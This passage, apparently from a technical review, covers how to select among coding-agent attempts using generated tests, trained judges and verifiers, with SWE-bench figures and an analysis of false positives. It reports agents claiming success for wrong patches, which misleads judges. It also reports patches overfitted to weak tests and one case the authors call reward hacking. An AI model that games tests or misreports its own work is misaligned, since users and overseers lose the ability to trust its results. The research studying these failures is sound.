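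Ehrlich and colleagues also had the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 write the tests and patches for a random 100 of the issues. When they chose patches by counting test passes, the DeepSeek version solved 39.7% and the Claude version 45.7%. DeepSeek's provider charged less than a tenth as much as Claude's, and DeepSeek's coverage was still rising with more attempts. The comparison leaves out the final stage, in which Claude wrote new tests to distinguish between the top three patches, and both versions used files that Claude had ranked. A fully open version might therefore have done somewhat worse.

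### One open model in both roles

Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter open-weight model from Moonshot AI, writes both the patches and the tests. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, trained it for the two jobs and had it produce 40 patches and 40 tests per issue, in a fixed sequence of steps like that of Agentless. After discarding tests that don't fail on the unpatched code, they give each patch a score:

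score = (failing tests that now pass ÷ all failing tests) + (passing tests that still pass ÷ all passing tests)

The model adds each new test to one of the project's existing test files, and the counts include every test in those files. The first part of the score therefore measures whether the patch fixes the fault, and the second measures whether it breaks anything else. The patch with the highest total score is selected. For example, a patch that fixes 30 of 40 failing tests and keeps 190 of 200 passing tests working scores 0.75 + 0.95 = 1.70.

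On SWE-bench Verified, the share of issues solved rose from 48.0% with one patch and one test to 60.4% with 40 of each. Three patches and three tests did better than a majority vote over 40 patches without tests. Perfect selection would have solved at least 73.8%, because 30 patches had that coverage. As with CodeMonkeys, the tests recovered no more than about half of the possible improvement.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) applies a similar method to models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on many desktop computers. It ranks patches first by the regression tests they pass, then by their results on a selection from 40 generated reproduction tests. The paper reports that this method substantially improves results on SWE-bench Verified.

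### How a faulty test can eliminate the right patch

Suppose a function turns text such as "1h30m" into a number of minutes, but crashes on "45m" because the hours are missing. According to the issue, it should return the number 45. A model writes three patches. Patch A correctly returns the number 45. Patch B returns the text "45", which the rest of the program can't use in sums. Patch C returns nothing. The model also writes four tests, but misreads the issue when writing the last one.

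| What the test checks for "45m" | Patch A (correct) | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The function doesn't crash | pass | pass | pass |
| 2. Printing the result shows 45 | pass | pass | fail |
| 3. Adding 15 to the result gives 60 | pass | fail | fail |
| 4. The result is the text "45" (faulty test) | fail | pass | fail |
| **Tests passed** | 3 | 3 | 1 |

All four tests fail on the unpatched code because it crashes, so checking that each test fails before patching doesn't reveal that test 4 is wrong. Patch A would beat patch B by three passes to two without test 4, but including it produces a tie, and a rule that prefers the shorter patch might then choose B. If the model makes the same mistake in a fifth test, B wins. A system that uses only one reproduction test, as Agentless does, eliminates A if it picks test 4.

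Even leading models often write tests that reject correct patches. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 issues and ran them on 82,579 patches that the official tests had marked as correct or incorrect. Tests by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.57% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. For the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were 82.53% and 49.36%. Everyday bugs may be easier, since the researchers had removed issues that the agents consistently reproduced.

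In one issue, the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test failed on the faulty code and passed with the human-written fix, as it should. But the test also required an error when the setting was empty, which the issue did not specify, so it rejected a correct patch.

Tests like these can still help rank patches. On average, correct patches passed GPT-5.6 Sol's tests about half the time and wrong ones at most 11% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that a patch is correct, while a failure is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. This is a reason to count how many tests each patch passes rather than reject every patch that fails one. Counting helps less if the model misreads the issue in the same way each time it writes a test.

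Training can make a small model much better at writing tests that distinguish correct patches from wrong ones. Lu and colleagues started with a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that they had trained to repair code. Its tests accepted 25.28% of correct patches and rejected 20.75% of wrong ones. After they added examples of good test writing to its training, these figures rose to 51.62% and 72.14%. The model also became better at repairing bugs. Other systems, such as R2E-Gym, supplement generated tests with trained judges.

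### What it takes to run the tests

Tests can only run if the project itself runs on the developer's machine, with the right versions of the other software it depends on. Agents often don't know how a project runs its tests. Django, a web framework, has its own test program, for example. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes repeated failures that can result when an agent doesn't know the right test program, folder or configuration. On a SymPy issue, one agent ran the same test eight times within nine steps, filtering the output in different ways to diagnose two errors.

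Running every test on every patch also takes time. Ten patches and ten tests require 100 runs per issue, and 40 of each require 1,600. At ten seconds per run, 1,600 runs would take almost four and a half hours one after another. The tests can run in parallel, and most need only ordinary processors, which leaves the graphics card free for the model. CodeMonkeys stops any generated test after 100 seconds. Its $2,291.90 bill covers only the models, so the test runs cost extra.

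The results also have to be repeatable. Generated tests, like some of the hidden tests in SWE-bench Lite, can be flaky if they depend on the time of day, random numbers or an outside website. Files left over from one test can also affect the result of another. Lu and colleagues start every run from a clean copy of the project, repeat any run with inconsistent results, and count the patch as neither accepted nor rejected if the results still disagree. A developer can do the same, and should keep each copy isolated from the rest of the computer because nobody has read the code the model wrote.

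### Cheaper attempts and better tests

Generating attempts is usually the largest expense, and *SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reduces it by reusing parts of earlier attempts. The first attempt starts from scratch, and each of the next nine is equally likely to start from scratch or resume an earlier attempt partway through. SWE-Replay resumes only attempts whose patches broke no regression tests. It is more likely to resume from points where the agent had read an unusual combination of files, and from steps where the model had written many paragraphs of reasoning, which Ding and Zhang take as a sign of a difficult decision. It restores the project to its state at that point, has the model take the step again and lets the agent continue.

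With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut the cost of ten attempts on SWE-bench Verified by 17.4%, from $2.88 to $2.38 per issue. The share of issues solved barely changed, at 75.6% compared with 75.4%. With the open-weight model Devstral-Small-2 and the same scaffold, the cost fell by 11.1%, and the share solved rose from 62.2% to 63.2%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the saving was only 3.1%. These figures assume that the provider charges less for text the model has already processed, so savings on a user's own hardware may differ.

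Ding and Zhang consider generated tests too unreliable and choose a patch using only regression tests and a majority vote. This avoids the work of writing and running more tests. In Agentless, however, reproduction tests accounted for 15 of the 19 additional issues solved through testing, so leaving them out may lose some correct solutions. Resumed attempts also share their early steps, so agreement among their patches is presumably less informative than agreement among independent attempts.

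*EGSS* (Mao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) saves tokens by exploring alternatives only at steps where the model is unsure which tool to use next. It merges the tests generated in all the attempts into one suite, because an agent's own tests often miss its mistakes. Kimi-K2-Instruct tested its own patch in 440 of 500 attempts, and 157 of those patches were still wrong. EGSS discards patches that fail too much of the merged suite, and several models vote on the rest. It raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved from 63.2% to 72.2% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and from 65.8% to 74.6% for GLM-4.6, both open-weight models. It also used over 28% fewer tokens than existing methods that rely on multiple attempts.

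CodeMonkeys runs every patch against every test, but uses the results only to choose a patch. *TEX* (Gokul, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach so that the agents also learn from the results. Four agents running Claude Sonnet 4 each write a patch and a test, see how they did against the other agents' tests and patches, and revise them over three rounds. A patch that fails most of the tests probably doesn't fix the bug, for example, but a test that every patch fails may be too strict.

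The researchers counted a test as good if it failed on the faulty code and passed with the human fix. Agents succeeded 71.3% of the time when they wrote only tests and 77.4% when they also wrote a patch. This supports CodeMonkeys' practice of pairing tests with patches. With feedback and a final vote, the success rate rose to 86.4%, and most of the gain came in the first round.

The patches improved much less. Three rounds of revision raised the average success rate of a single patch from 57.8% to 59.8%, at 12 times the cost of one agent working alone. Four agents without any feedback would cost a third as much, and at least one of their four patches was correct for 68.4% of the issues. Better selection could therefore add up to ten percentage points, compared with two from revision.

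## Trained models that judge solutions

Some projects are too hard to install and test, and even when tests run, several patches often pass the same ones. A language model can instead read each attempt and estimate how likely it is to be correct. Such a model is called a learned verifier, or judge for short.

Early results, which came from mathematics rather than code, were discouraging. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 128 MATH problems 10,000 times each and tried three ways of choosing an answer without an oracle: taking the most common answer, taking the one that a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) scored highest, and holding a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 answers per problem, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the selection method that improved most went only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The extra answers included correct ones for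 about 20 more problems, but that method chose a correct answer for only about one more.

As with patches, voting misses a correct answer when a particular wrong answer is more common. A reward model could in principle pick out one correct answer among thousands of wrong ones. The model that Brown and colleagues used couldn't do this reliably, although it ranked highly for reasoning at the time. A judge of coding agents has more evidence, because the record of an attempt includes the searches, edits and test runs that led to the patch.

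### Building a judge

Most judges of coding agents are made in much the same way. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *SWE-RM*. They had agents based on Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet 4 make more than 400,000 attempts at training tasks, then ran each task's tests to label every attempt as a success or a failure. They discarded attempts that were incomplete or had faulty commands, and dropped tasks that no agent ever solved, since their tests might be unfair. About 100,000 attempts from some 170 projects remained.

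Next, they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses three billion of them at a time, to predict the labels. The model reads the whole record of an attempt, the final patch, and then a question asking whether the agent resolved the issue. It answers with a single token, YES or NO. Training took about 20 hours on four servers with Nvidia H100 cards.

To rank new attempts, the software uses the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible answers:

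score = P(YES) ÷ (P(YES) + P(NO))

If YES has a probability of 0.6 and NO has 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The score is needed to rank the attempts because the judge might output YES for 20 of 32. The attempt with the highest score is chosen. Tests are needed only to train the judge, so it can score a patch for a project that the user has never managed to run.

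Judging also takes fairly little compute because the model writes only one token, though it has to read a long record first. Shum and colleagues note that two Nvidia A100 data-center cards can easily run their judge with room for 256,000 tokens.

Judges trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts sometimes made worse choices as the number of candidates grew, because each additional candidate was another chance for a wrong attempt to get the highest score. Beyond about 25,000 training attempts, the choices improved little, but the scores kept getting more reliable. The average difference between a score and the actual success rate of similarly scored attempts fell from 0.48 with 500 training attempts to 0.07 with 100,000.

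A developer with a single bug could keep making attempts until one scores above, say, 0.9, and hand the bug to a person if none does. This only works if the scores are reliable, meaning that most attempts that score above 0.9 are correct.

### Judges that reason, predict test results or use rubrics

Other judges write more than one word. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* uses an ordinary model with no extra training. The model sees two attempts at the same task, analyses them in writing and then rates each on a 20-point scale. Judges of this kind usually keep only the most likely rating, which produced ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* instead weights every rating by its probability:

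score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 20·p(20)

If a judge model gives ratings of 14 and 15 equal probability, the attempt scores 14.5 and ranks above one that the model is certain deserves a 14. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, finer scores raised the share of pairs in which the correct attempt scored higher than the wrong one from 73.1% to 77.5%. Guessing would give 50%. Scoring three criteria separately and combining the results gave 78.3%.

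Comparing every pair among 20 attempts would take 190 comparisons. The method instead runs a tournament that first compares each attempt with two others, then compares the leaders with all the rest. With three leaders, that takes 74 comparisons. The scores depend on token probabilities, which someone running an open-weight model can always read but some providers of closed models hide.

A trained model can also predict the feedback that running the code would give. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes SWE-World as a system that does this. It avoids having to install the project, but the prediction may be wrong even if the test is right.

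A rubric judge lists what a good patch for the issue must do and then grades each patch against the list. *Agentic Rubrics*, for example, grades Qwen3-32B's patches this way. A developer can check a rubric for misunderstandings, which is impossible with only a score, such as 0.75.

### Results on software issues

SWE-Gym, an early collection of training tasks for coding agents, came with a judge trained on only 2,636 attempts. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that SWE-Gym's agent, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 32.0% when the judge chose among 16 attempts.

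Jain and colleagues trained a stronger agent from the same base model and combined a judge with tests. Their agent solved 34.4% of the issues with one attempt. For 64.4% of the issues, at least one of 26 attempts was correct. A judge with 14 billion parameters raised the share solved to 42.8%, and tests alone raised it to 43.7%. Both had levelled off at these figures, so more attempts would have added little. Using the judge and tests together raised the share to 51.0%.

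In the combined method, the judge scores all 26 patches, and the system keeps only those with the highest scores. It then runs regression tests and tests written by a second trained agent. The system picks the patch that passes the most of the second agent's tests, using the judge's score to break ties.

Patches often tie on the generated tests. For most issues, fewer than 20% of these tests gave different results for the leading correct and incorrect patches. The judge's scores almost never tie, but a patch that plainly doesn't work can still get a high score, and tests can catch this. Removing low-scoring patches first also limits the damage from faulty tests that reject correct patches and accept wrong ones. Without that step, the combined method solved 49.8%.

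Adding tests also helped more than adding patches. Increasing the number of patches from 16 to 21 raised the share solved from 47.6% to 48.4%. Running the test-writing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%, and those runs are usually much cheaper.

Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM, a judge that evaluates patches without running code. Choosing among 32 attempts per issue, it raised the share of issues solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max. On the same attempts, selection with Agentless-style generated tests solved 52.6% and 65.0%, and SWE-Gym's judge solved 51.2% and 65.4%. The older methods were about as good as picking a patch at random for these newer agents, or slightly worse.

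The developers of the new judge ran this comparison, and the older ones did better in a test by outsiders. Ludwig and colleagues tried four public judges, including ones from the SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym projects, on 32 attempts per issue by their own agents. Every judge improved results, by 2.9 to 7.9 percentage points. SWE-RM's gain of 10.4 points for Qwen3-Coder-Flash is larger, though the agents differed.

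Only some of these systems can be downloaded. Jain and colleagues released their 32-billion-parameter agent, and Ludwig and colleagues released theirs. The four judges that Ludwig and colleagues tested are also public. Shum and colleagues do not announce a release of SWE-RM's weights, so someone who wants to match its results at home would probably have to train a similar judge.

### The remaining gap

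Ludwig and colleagues at Nvidia also measured how much their judges missed. They trained their SWE-Hero agents, which are versions of Qwen2.5-Coder in three sizes, on attempts by a much larger open-weight model. The table below shows their results on SWE-bench Verified with the best of the four judges for each agent, alongside those of Jain and colleagues. The last column gives the share of the possible improvement over a single attempt that selection achieved.

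| Agent and selection method | Attempts | One attempt (pass@1) | Selected (best@k) | At least one correct (pass@k) | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym 32B, judge | 26 | 34.4% | 42.8% | 64.4% | 28% |
| R2E-Gym 32B, tests | 26 | 34.4% | 43.7% | 64.4% | 31% |
| R2E-Gym 32B, judge and tests | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |
| SWE-Hero 7B, judge | 32 | 50.0% | 57.9% | 76.0% | 30% |
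| SWE-Hero 14B, judge | 32 | 57.4% | 62.6% | 78.4% | 25% |
| SWE-Hero 32B, judge | 32 | 60.1% | 64.6% | 79.8% | 23% |

A judge alone achieved 23% to 30% of the possible improvement, with both weak and strong agents. The SWE-Hero figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the best of four judges, and a user would not know in advance which one that would be. Combining a judge with tests achieved about half of the possible improvement, roughly the same as CodeMonkeys achieved with generated tests and a final comparison by Claude.

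The gap also grows with the number of attempts. Ludwig and colleagues found that selected results were as much as 15 percentage points below coverage at 16 attempts, and between 15 and 18 points below at 32, even with the best judge for each agent. Later attempts still produced correct patches for issues that earlier attempts had not solved, but the judges often failed to choose them.

A larger judge did not clearly help. Two of the four judges came from the SWE-Lego project, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. Their results differed by less than a percentage point for every agent.

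Shum and colleagues do not report coverage for their 32 attempts, so it is unknown how much of the possible improvement SWE-RM achieved. Qwen3-Coder-Flash and SWE-Hero 7B solve about the same number of issues with one attempt. If their coverage is also similar, SWE-RM achieved a little over 40% of the possible improvement, which would be the best result here for a judge that doesn't run tests.

### Why correct patches are hard to recognise

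The first obstacle is the length of the attempts. Most earlier judges could read at most 32,000 tokens, but only 12.5% of the attempts that Shum and colleagues collected for one experiment were that short. With that limit, their judge's choices solved 67.4% of the issues, hardly more than the 67.0% that Qwen3-Coder-Max solved with one attempt. Raising the limit to 128,000 tokens let the judge read 99.5% of the attempts and increased the share solved to 73.0%. An attempt that is too long gets no score, so the judge can't choose it, even if it is the only correct one. Hard issues tend to produce the longest attempts, and correct patches for them are rare.

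Reading the whole record also has risks, because much of it is the agent's comments on its own work. Jain and colleagues trained versions of their judge that were given less of each attempt. The full version solved 42.8% of the issues, compared with 41.4% for a version without the agent's comments and 37.6% for a version with only the patch. The rest of the record therefore helps the judge, even though the patch alone determines whether the code works.

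The agent's comments can also mislead the judge. In one failed attempt at a SymPy issue, the agent listed what it had achieved and wrote that the fix worked, and the judge predicted success. Jain and colleagues found that the judge gave these two passages the most weight, though such measurements don't prove that the passages caused the mistake. An agent that has misread an issue can report success in the same words as one that has solved it, so a judge that relies on the report will accept both.

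Near misses are even harder to judge. A wrong patch may edit the right function, fix the example in the issue and differ from a correct patch by a single condition. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* describes a task in which agents had to make a slow database query faster without changing its results. Two attempts produced faster queries. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results. The other never checked its query against the real database, and its answer was wrong. The judge identified the missing check but described the difference mildly, for example by calling one attempt "slightly cleaner". On a coarse rating scale, the two attempts could easily have received the same score.

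Common measures of a judge's accuracy can hide this weakness. Shum and colleagues calculated how often each judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. For attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the figure was 77.6% for SWE-Gym's judge and 78.3% for SWE-RM. Yet when each judge chose among 32 attempts per issue, SWE-Gym's choices solved 51.2% of the issues and SWE-RM's solved 62.0%. This is probably because the measure pools attempts at all 500 issues, so a judge can do well by recognising which issues are easy. To choose a patch, the judge must rank attempts at the same issue, and only the top-ranked attempt counts.

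### Judges from the second half of 2026

*LLM-as-a-Verifier*, which appeared in July 2026, tested its method on SWE-bench Verified using attempts by three different models. In October, *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method in a setting closer to a local user's, where one model makes three attempts at each issue and then judges them itself. For MiniMax-M2.7, the share of issues solved rose only from 75.47% to 75.85%, although at least one attempt was correct for 82.20% of them. For the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share solved rose from 72.60% to 74.30%, and at least one attempt was correct for 80.60%. Three attempts and the judging cost 3.5 times as much as a single attempt for MiniMax-M2.7 and 4.2 times as much for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

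Zou and colleagues propose judging single steps instead, before a bad decision ruins the attempt. Their judge, a version of Qwen3.5-4B that they have released, scores each command that the agent proposes. If the score is high enough, the agent carries on. Otherwise it proposes alternatives, and the judge picks one. To label the training data, the researchers tried several commands at each of 6,000 points in successful attempts and had GPT-5.6 grade them after seeing what each one did. They didn't use final test results as labels because it is hard to tell from an attempt's outcome which of its 40 or so steps were good.

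The judge requested alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps. It raised the share of tasks solved from 75.47% to 77.20% for MiniMax-M2.7, at 9% extra cost, and from 72.60% to 74.27% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 13%. These costs exclude running the judge, which Zou and colleagues treat as free because it is small and runs locally. On a home computer, the judge would have to share the graphics card with the agent.

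The gains are also small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.4 points for MiniMax-M2.7 without a judge. An untrained Qwen3.5-4B in the same role reached 76.93%, so training may have contributed little to accuracy, though it reduced the number of steps that needed alternatives. A trained version that scored commands without writing a rubric also reached 76.93%. Asking for alternatives at every step was no better than asking occasionally. When MiniMax-M2.7 judged all of its own steps, it solved 75.27% of the issues at more than three times the cost of working without a judge.

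In November, *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the judge that reads an attempt with one that runs checks on it. One model turns the task description into a list of requirements without seeing the attempt, so that the agent's account of its work can't influence the list. Another looks for missing or overly strict requirements. Further models then devise a check for each requirement, run it on the files the agent left and review the evidence. A requirement that the system can't check never counts as a pass. An ordinary program combines the results and ranks the attempts.

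Sun and colleagues tested this on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with five recorded attempts each. All five attempts succeeded on 50 tasks and all five failed on three, so the choice of attempt could change the result only on the other 36.

| Selection method | Judging model | All 89 tasks | The 36 tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, written scores | GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
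| *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, token probabilities | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 78 | about 28 |
| *Agent-as-a-Verifier* | GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Perfect selection | – | 86 | 36 |

With the same judging model, running checks solved six more tasks than scoring the text. Of the 180 written scores, 139 fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so very small differences decided many of the choices. However, the scoring rule favors the new method. It counts a task as solved if any of the attempts tied for first place is correct, but a user would have to pick one.

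The six mistakes show three ways a judge that runs its own checks can fail. On two tasks, the system accepted a wrong attempt because it relied on files the agent had changed. On another two, it rejected the only correct attempt because it read a requirement too literally. On the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks, one of which needed an image-analysis model that was too demanding for the test environment.

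Running checks can also reveal faults that a benchmark's own tests miss. One task was to write a fast program that finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector. After trying 4,083 matrices, the system found one for which the program's answer broke the condition stated in the task. The program had passed the official tests because they checked only one random matrix of each size. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited a weak test. It may equally have been a rounding error, since the matrix combined extremely large numbers with small ones.

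The same system can check an agent's work in progress. With these checks, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63, but runs took about ten times as long. The unaided agent made only one attempt and did not get the extra time, so further attempts might have produced part of the gain.

The middle row of the table may matter most to someone running an open model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged its own recorded attempts using its token probabilities and came within about two tasks of the more elaborate system. Both methods did much better here than judges have done on SWE-bench Verified, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash achieved only a fifth of the possible improvement by judging its own attempts.

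## When wrong solutions pass the check

Judges and generated tests often fail to choose a correct attempt when there is one. They can also accept a wrong attempt, which limits how much extra attempts can help an agent that stops at the first accepted one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues that some weak models can therefore never match a strong one, however many attempts they make.

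### The ceiling

Their argument concerns an agent that keeps making attempts until the verifier accepts one, then submits it. Given enough attempts, the verifier will almost certainly accept something. The agent's accuracy then equals the probability that an accepted attempt is correct, P(correct | accepted). More attempts don't change this probability, because the model and verifier stay the same. If a stronger model's first answers are right more often than a weaker model's accepted ones, the weaker model can't catch up by making more attempts.

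The ceiling depends on the chance p that a single attempt is correct, the share c of correct attempts that the verifier accepts, and the share f of wrong attempts that it accepts, called the false positive rate:

P(correct | accepted) = c·p ÷ (c·p + f·(1−p))

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct patch and 5% of wrong ones. If a model has a 10% chance of fixing an issue on each attempt, 1,000 attempts produce about 100 correct patches and 900 wrong ones. The verifier accepts all the correct patches and about 45 of the wrong ones, so about 69% of accepted patches are correct. If the chance is 1%, the verifier accepts about 10 correct patches and 50 wrong ones, so only about 17% of accepted patches are correct.

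Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a limited number of attempts, N. If s is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, right or wrong, then

P(success) = P(correct | accepted) × (1 − (1−s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. The table applies the formula to the two issues.

| Attempts | 10% issue, oracle | 10% issue, 5% false positives | 1% issue, oracle | 1% issue, 5% false positives |
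|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 10% | 8% |
| 50 | 99% | 69% | 39% | 16% |
| 250 | 100% | 69% | 92% | 17% |

With few attempts, the imperfect verifier does almost as well as the oracle, because it has had few chances to accept a wrong patch. By 250 attempts at the harder issue, it returns a wrong patch 83% of the time.

A verifier that rejects correct attempts lowers the ceiling if it also accepts some wrong ones, because each retry is another chance for a wrong patch to pass. If the verifier in the example also rejected half of the correct patches, the ceiling for the easier issue would fall from 69% to 53%. Stroebl and colleagues consider these false negatives less of a problem because the agent can try again, which is true if the verifier never accepts a wrong attempt.

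### Why hard problems suffer most

A hard problem produces many wrong attempts for each correct one, so even a small false positive rate can let through more wrong attempts than correct ones. For 90% of accepted patches to be correct on the issue with a 1% success rate, the verifier could accept only about one in every 900 wrong patches.

Meir and colleagues show the effect by adding random errors to a verifier for Llama 3.1 8B. When the verifier accepted 25% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct ones, the share of GSM8K problems solved levelled off at 90.3%, compared with 99.0% with a perfect verifier. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, the share levelled off at 63.1%, while with a perfect verifier it had reached 87.0% and was still rising.

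Hard tasks also make up a growing share of those without an accepted solution as attempts continue. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which every task is either easy or hard. For short programming tasks, they estimate that 58% are easy and that Llama 3.1 8B solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The table shows what these values imply for each attempt if the tests have rejected all the earlier ones.

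| Attempt | Chance the task is hard | Chance of accepting a correct program | Chance of accepting a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, the agent is more likely to submit a wrong program than a correct one.

### The experiment on short programs

Stroebl and colleagues tested the argument on HumanEval, the set of short Python functions from the Codex paper, and MBPP, a similar set of simple tasks. They used each benchmark's original human-written tests as the verifier, then checked whether the accepted programs were correct using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, much larger test suites that other researchers had published. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP.

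Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For many of these models, the accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of attempts would close the gap. Tasks with poor tests caused most of this effect. For example, one task asked for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's version turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

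Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs and found that GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the original tests 31% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result from Stroebl and colleagues, who measured how many accepted programs were wrong, whereas Iyengar measured how many wrong programs the tests accepted. Both results can hold because a strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are harder to detect.

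Suppose a strong model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass the tests. About 5% of its accepted programs are then wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and only 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. A test suite's false positive rate therefore depends on the model, and a user who switches to a better model needs to measure it again.

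The extended tests have faults too. Stroebl and colleagues write that the true gap is even larger if some wrong programs pass them. But the extended tests can also reject correct programs, which would make the measured gap too large. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports an inspection of programs that passed MBPP's original tests but failed stricter ones. Only about half were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP tasks whose extended tests were clearly faulty, which should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

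### When a wrong answer has a cost

In practice, a wrong answer is often worse than no answer, although the two have counted the same so far. A faulty patch can end up in a product, and a false report of a security flaw wastes a maintainer's time. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each correct answer a value of 1, subtracted a penalty C for each wrong answer that passed, and scored a missing answer as 0. They calculated the average reward on HumanEval for every attempt limit up to 200.

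When a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested, even though the calculation ignored the computing used. Later attempts mostly went to hard tasks, where the expected harm from wrong answers outweighed the benefit of correct ones.

Another attempt is worth making only if an accepted answer would be right with a probability above C ÷ (1 + C), where C is the harm from accepting a wrong answer divided by the benefit of accepting a right one. When C is 4, the threshold is 80%. If the verifier accepts every correct patch and 5% of wrong ones, the language model would then need at least a 17% chance of fixing the issue on each attempt. If C is high enough, the best number of attempts is zero. In the researchers' model with easy and hard tasks, the best number was zero for almost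 every language model when C was 10.

The best limit on attempts varied widely between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the false positive rate rose slowly with more attempts, so the best limit was much higher when wrong answers did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they did not estimate C for any real use. It might be well below 1 for a developer who reads every patch and can reject a bad one in a minute, and very high for someone who installs patches without reading them.

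### Wrong patches in real projects

When a coding agent changes a large project, its user may have only model-written tests to check the result. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation on 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified, using one patch from Agentless and one test from a separate test generator for each issue. Of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed the generated test, 50 (21.8%) failed the benchmark's own tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed them.

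The ceiling argument assumes that attempts are independent, but many agents revise a patch after seeing a test fail. Ahmed and colleagues let the models revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. After these revisions, another 22 of Claude's patches passed the generated tests, but 14 of them failed the benchmark's tests. Another 22 of GPT-4o's patches also passed the generated tests, and 13 of those failed the benchmark's. These issues were probably harder, since the first patch had not passed, but the revisions also fitted the patches to imperfect tests.

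One issue asked Django to display certain values as JSON. Claude's revised patch did this for the example in the issue, so it passed the generated test. For a value that can't be converted to JSON, the patch displayed an empty placeholder, but the hidden test expected the value in its usual Python form.

Even the benchmark's tests accept wrong patches. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that, on average, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed when researchers ran each project's full set of tests, instead of only the test files that the human fix had changed. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote additional tests, which rejected 19.78% of the passing patches from 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

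Some of those rejected patches may be correct. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that Yu and colleagues first had to revise or remove tests for 53 of the 500 issues because the tests depended on details of the human fix. The remaining tests could contain similar mistakes.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger share of wrong patches from a small open-weight model. The paper audited 1,854 different patches by Qwen3.5-9B that had passed the tests of SWE-Gym's training tasks. A patch counted as wrong only if two AI models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. The audit classified 26.1% of the patches as wrong and another 37.3% as uncertain. Two of the researchers each checked 15 of the patches classified as wrong, and one agreed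 on 10 and the other on 12, so some of the audit's verdicts were mistaken.

Zhang and colleagues also found that, at every level of difficulty, between 19% and 36% of passing patches were wrong, even on tasks where all eight attempts passed. If the tests had the same false positive rate on every task, nearly all passing patches on the easiest tasks would be correct. It seems more likely that the tests for some tasks miss a mistake the model makes repeatedly, which makes those tasks look easy. More attempts at those tasks would then produce more patches with the same fault.

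### Current error rates

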